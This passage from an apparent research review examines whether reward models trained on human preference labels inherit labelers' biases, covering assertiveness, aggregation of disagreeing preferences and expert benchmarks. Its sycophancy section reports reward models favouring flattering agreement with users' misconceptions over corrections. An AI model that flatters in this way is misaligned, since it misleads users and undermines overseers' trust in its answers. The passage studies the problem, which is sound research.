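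This is a systematic error, and measuring agreement between crowdworkers does little to reveal it. In a related experiment with the same list of errors, crowdworkers' agreement about factual errors was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Hosking and colleagues call that good agreement.

The related experiment also measured how much each kind of error lowers a response's overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. A reward model trained on such ratings would get only a weak signal about truth. It might get a strong one about tone, since ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. But Hosking and colleagues caution that the correlation doesn't show which causes which, since better responses may sound more assertive.

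Crowdworkers also had trouble judging accuracy separately from other qualities. When the researchers showed them a response written for a different request, the crowdworkers marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

The study is limited as evidence about reward models. The researchers used their own labels as the expert standard, which they concede are not strictly unbiased, and they didn't train a reward model on the crowdworkers' ratings. In a preliminary comparison of finished chatbots, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses crowdworkers rated equally good. Those models differ in many other ways, so human feedback may not be the cause.

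### Flattering answers

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested people and a reward model on the same pairs. Sycophancy here means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a false belief.

GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A formula that weighted these features predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices, about as many as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The crowdworkers also favored truthful responses.

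Training on these labels therefore pushes a reward model partly toward flattery and partly toward truth. To test which it would favor when the two conflict, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that it is dangerous to wake a sleepwalker. In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. One response agrees persuasively, and another corrects the user and explains why the belief is wrong.

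The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 usually scored an explained correction of a misconception higher than a flattering response. But on the hardest eighth of the misconceptions, it scored the flattering response higher 45% of the time. When the correction was a bare statement such as "I don't think that's right", the flattering response scored higher in 95% of all cases. That result is weaker evidence against the model, because a one-line correction isn't very helpful.

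Five crowdworkers then chose between the flattering response and the explained correction in each pair, without looking anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The model showed the same broad pattern, though Sharma and colleagues plot the crowdworkers' error rates without giving the numbers.

Comparing the two error rates more closely would be unfair to the reward model. To make the flattering responses convincing, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest. The test therefore consists of false responses to which reward models are likely to give high scores. The researchers also ranked difficulty by how likely Claude 2 was to call the misconception true, so the hardest items are hard for a language model but not necessarily for people.

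The 45% figure is also imprecise. Each difficulty level has about 33 misconceptions, so 45% is roughly 15 errors, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Some of the hardest items are debatable, such as the claim that "we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misconceptions they used may be true.

These crowdworkers also didn't train the model, which had learned from earlier human judgments of helpfulness and from AI judgments of harmlessness. The experiment shows that a reward model and a group of people can favor the same kind of falsehood, but it can't show that the model got this weakness from its labelers or that it avoided any of their weaknesses.

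In one variation, the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asks for factual accuracy and the assistant agrees to provide it. They then used the reward model to choose among up to 4,096 responses from a chatbot told to deceive. It chose truthful responses more often with the added exchange than without it, so it could evidently detect some falsehoods that it otherwise scored highly.

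On the hardest misconceptions, the 4,096 responses included a truthful one about 75% of the time, but without the added exchange the reward model picked a truthful one only about 25% of the time. The model had retained at least some of its knowledge of the facts after training on labels, but that knowledge did not reliably determine its scores. Improvement from the added exchange still does not amount to correcting the labelers, because the exchange changes what the user wants. Labelers might also choose the truthful response more often for a user who had just asked for accuracy.

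The same reward model could also reduce flattery. When it picked the best of up to 32 ordinary responses from an earlier chatbot, the chosen responses were less likely than the chatbot's usual ones to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

Newer work suggests that the bias in human labels toward validating the user is small and uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines Anthropic's dataset, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The responses people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

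A bias confined to certain topics or users may be easier for a reward model to correct than a general one. In the film-review experiment by Lang and colleagues, a model corrected wrong labels on reviews that it grouped with similar, correctly labeled ones. If labelers reward flattery about diets but not about history, a model that learns a general preference for accurate answers could apply it to diets too. It could instead learn the exception if it has enough labels and can recognize the topic. Testing this would require the choices of the labelers who trained the model, along with verified answers on both topics.

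### Disagreement that isn't error

So far, the right answer has depended on facts or on a purpose researchers had set, but many pairs have neither. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes a close reading of pairs that labelers disagreed on, 100 from each of two datasets. Some disagreements came from taste, such as in requests for creative writing. Others concerned how long a response should be, how to organize it, or what background the reader had. Labelers also disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better.

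Labelers can share a bias and still have real disagreements. For example, they favor longer responses on average, but individuals often want different lengths. A reward model that always prefers the longer response will predict some people's preferences correctly and get others wrong.

Such pairs are common. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) drew 150 pairs at random from six preference datasets and asked three people to classify them. About two thirds had prompts with several correct answers. The three also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The researchers then compared the average estimate with the predictions of a widely used public reward model.

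The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real, although the benchmark was three people's guesses about other people rather than a vote. The model learned from single choices between two responses, which can't show whether nearly everyone would choose the same way.

Padmakumar and colleagues tried to supply that information by having Llama 3 judge each training pair ten times. They then trained a new reward model to leave a larger score gap where those judgments agreed. The correlation rose to 0.63 on prompts with several correct answers and stayed at 0.80 on the others. The gain is small given how few pairs there were. The method also assumes that one model's varied judgments resemble the disagreements of a population, and the researchers say the evidence for this is mixed.

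### How a reward model combines different aims

When labelers want different things, a reward model has to combine their preferences into one score per output. With two outputs, the gap between the scores reproduces the labelers' split. With three or more, one set of scores may not reproduce the split on each pair, and the resulting compromise can be surprising.

Suppose 100 labelers compare a brief, a medium and a long answer to the same question. Sixty want a quick answer, so they rank the answers brief, medium, long. The other 40 want some explanation and rank them medium, long, brief. The table shows how often each answer wins.

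| Answer | Against brief | Against medium | Against long | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Labelers prefer the brief answer to each of the other two by 60% to 40%. But a reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair of answers gives the medium answer the highest score. It predicts that 58% of labelers prefer medium to brief, when only 40% do.

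This happens because minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss makes each answer's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted chance of beating every rival, so the answer with the most wins overall must have the highest score. Ranking options by their total wins is a voting method called the Borda count.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that if labels depend on something the reward model can't see, such as each labeler's aims, ordinary training ranks outputs by their Borda count. The proof assumes that labelers compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each output any score. As a remedy, the paper proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each output, so that a wide range signals disagreement.

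Whether the medium answer should win is debatable. Nobody ranks it last, so it is a reasonable compromise when the user's preference is unknown. But most labelers prefer the brief answer, which would have scored highest if they had never seen the long answer that few people like.

This can be mistaken for a reward model correcting its labelers. In the example, the model scores medium answers above brief ones, although 60% of its labelers prefer brief. A researcher who prefers medium answers would conclude that the model was right where most labelers were wrong, even though it has no information about the question that the labelers lack. To rule this out, a test needs pairs whose right answer doesn't depend on what the reader wants.

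### Researchers as the standard

The early agreement studies mostly used researchers' own choices as the right answers. This is reasonable when the researchers have set a definite purpose for the task. OpenAI noticed the labelers' preference for copying because its researchers had a different idea of a good summary. If they had relied on agreement among labelers, the preference would have looked like a success. Researchers can also spend longer on each pair than a labeler who is paid to judge many.

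But a researcher's preference is not automatically better informed. On questions of taste, a researcher is one more person with a preference, and on questions of fact it is better to check the fact. Stiennon and colleagues themselves cautioned against treating researcher labels as a gold standard where people want different things. Researchers are also few and often have similar backgrounds, so they may share blind spots. In the earlier OpenAI project, researchers picked the same output from a set of four only about 60% of the time on Reddit summaries and on a task about cheerful writing, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

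Researchers in the summarization study agreed far more often on comparisons they had discussed, but they weren't necessarily right. Some may have noticed details they had missed earlier, while others may have deferred to a more confident colleague.

A later study separated these possibilities better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers, working alone, scored each group of three proposals. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then measured agreement between researchers in different pairs, who had not discussed the proposals with each other.

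Agreement was 53% before the discussions. Afterwards, it was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Researchers deferring to their partners can't easily explain this rise, because the other pair had a separate conversation. Some of the original disagreement came from misreadings of a proposal, which are random errors that discussion should remove. Researchers also disagreed about whether a technique would work, and more discussion might not settle that.

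### Expert judgment of research proposals

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held preferences with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the benchmark on 77% of them. They estimated this by drawing each proposal's score at random from researchers in the other discussion pair, so the two scores could come from different people. On the 50 pairs where one of those researchers had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

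The best language model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the benchmark on 60% of pairs, give or take about 10 points. Nearly all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

Baig and colleagues asked general language models to compare proposals, not reward models trained on crowd labels, so the models' scores don't show whether a reward model can outdo its labelers. The scores are still relevant to the idea that a model could correct people using what it learned before training on labels. It can do so only where it has the necessary judgment, and on this task the models seem to have had little of it, or at least to have used little.

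Fable 5 did better on pairs of proposals written for different research questions, matching the experts on 69% of 74 pairs. If those pairs are among the 92, it matched them on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals addressed the same question. That would be well below chance and would suggest a consistent mistake. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that when proposals share a question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it.

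In a comment on the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* fairly objects that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 put much effort into judging the proposals. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Either might have judged differently with more effort.

The benchmark also treats the experts' preferences as the right answers, so a model that judged proposals better than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. More effort would not remove this limit. No one ran the proposed projects to find out which were worth doing.

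Experiments with measurable results avoid this problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments and choosing between proposals are different skills, so this result doesn't contradict the low scores on TASTE. In *TasteVal*, the outcome of the experiments decided who was right, so a model could get credit for doing better than the experts.
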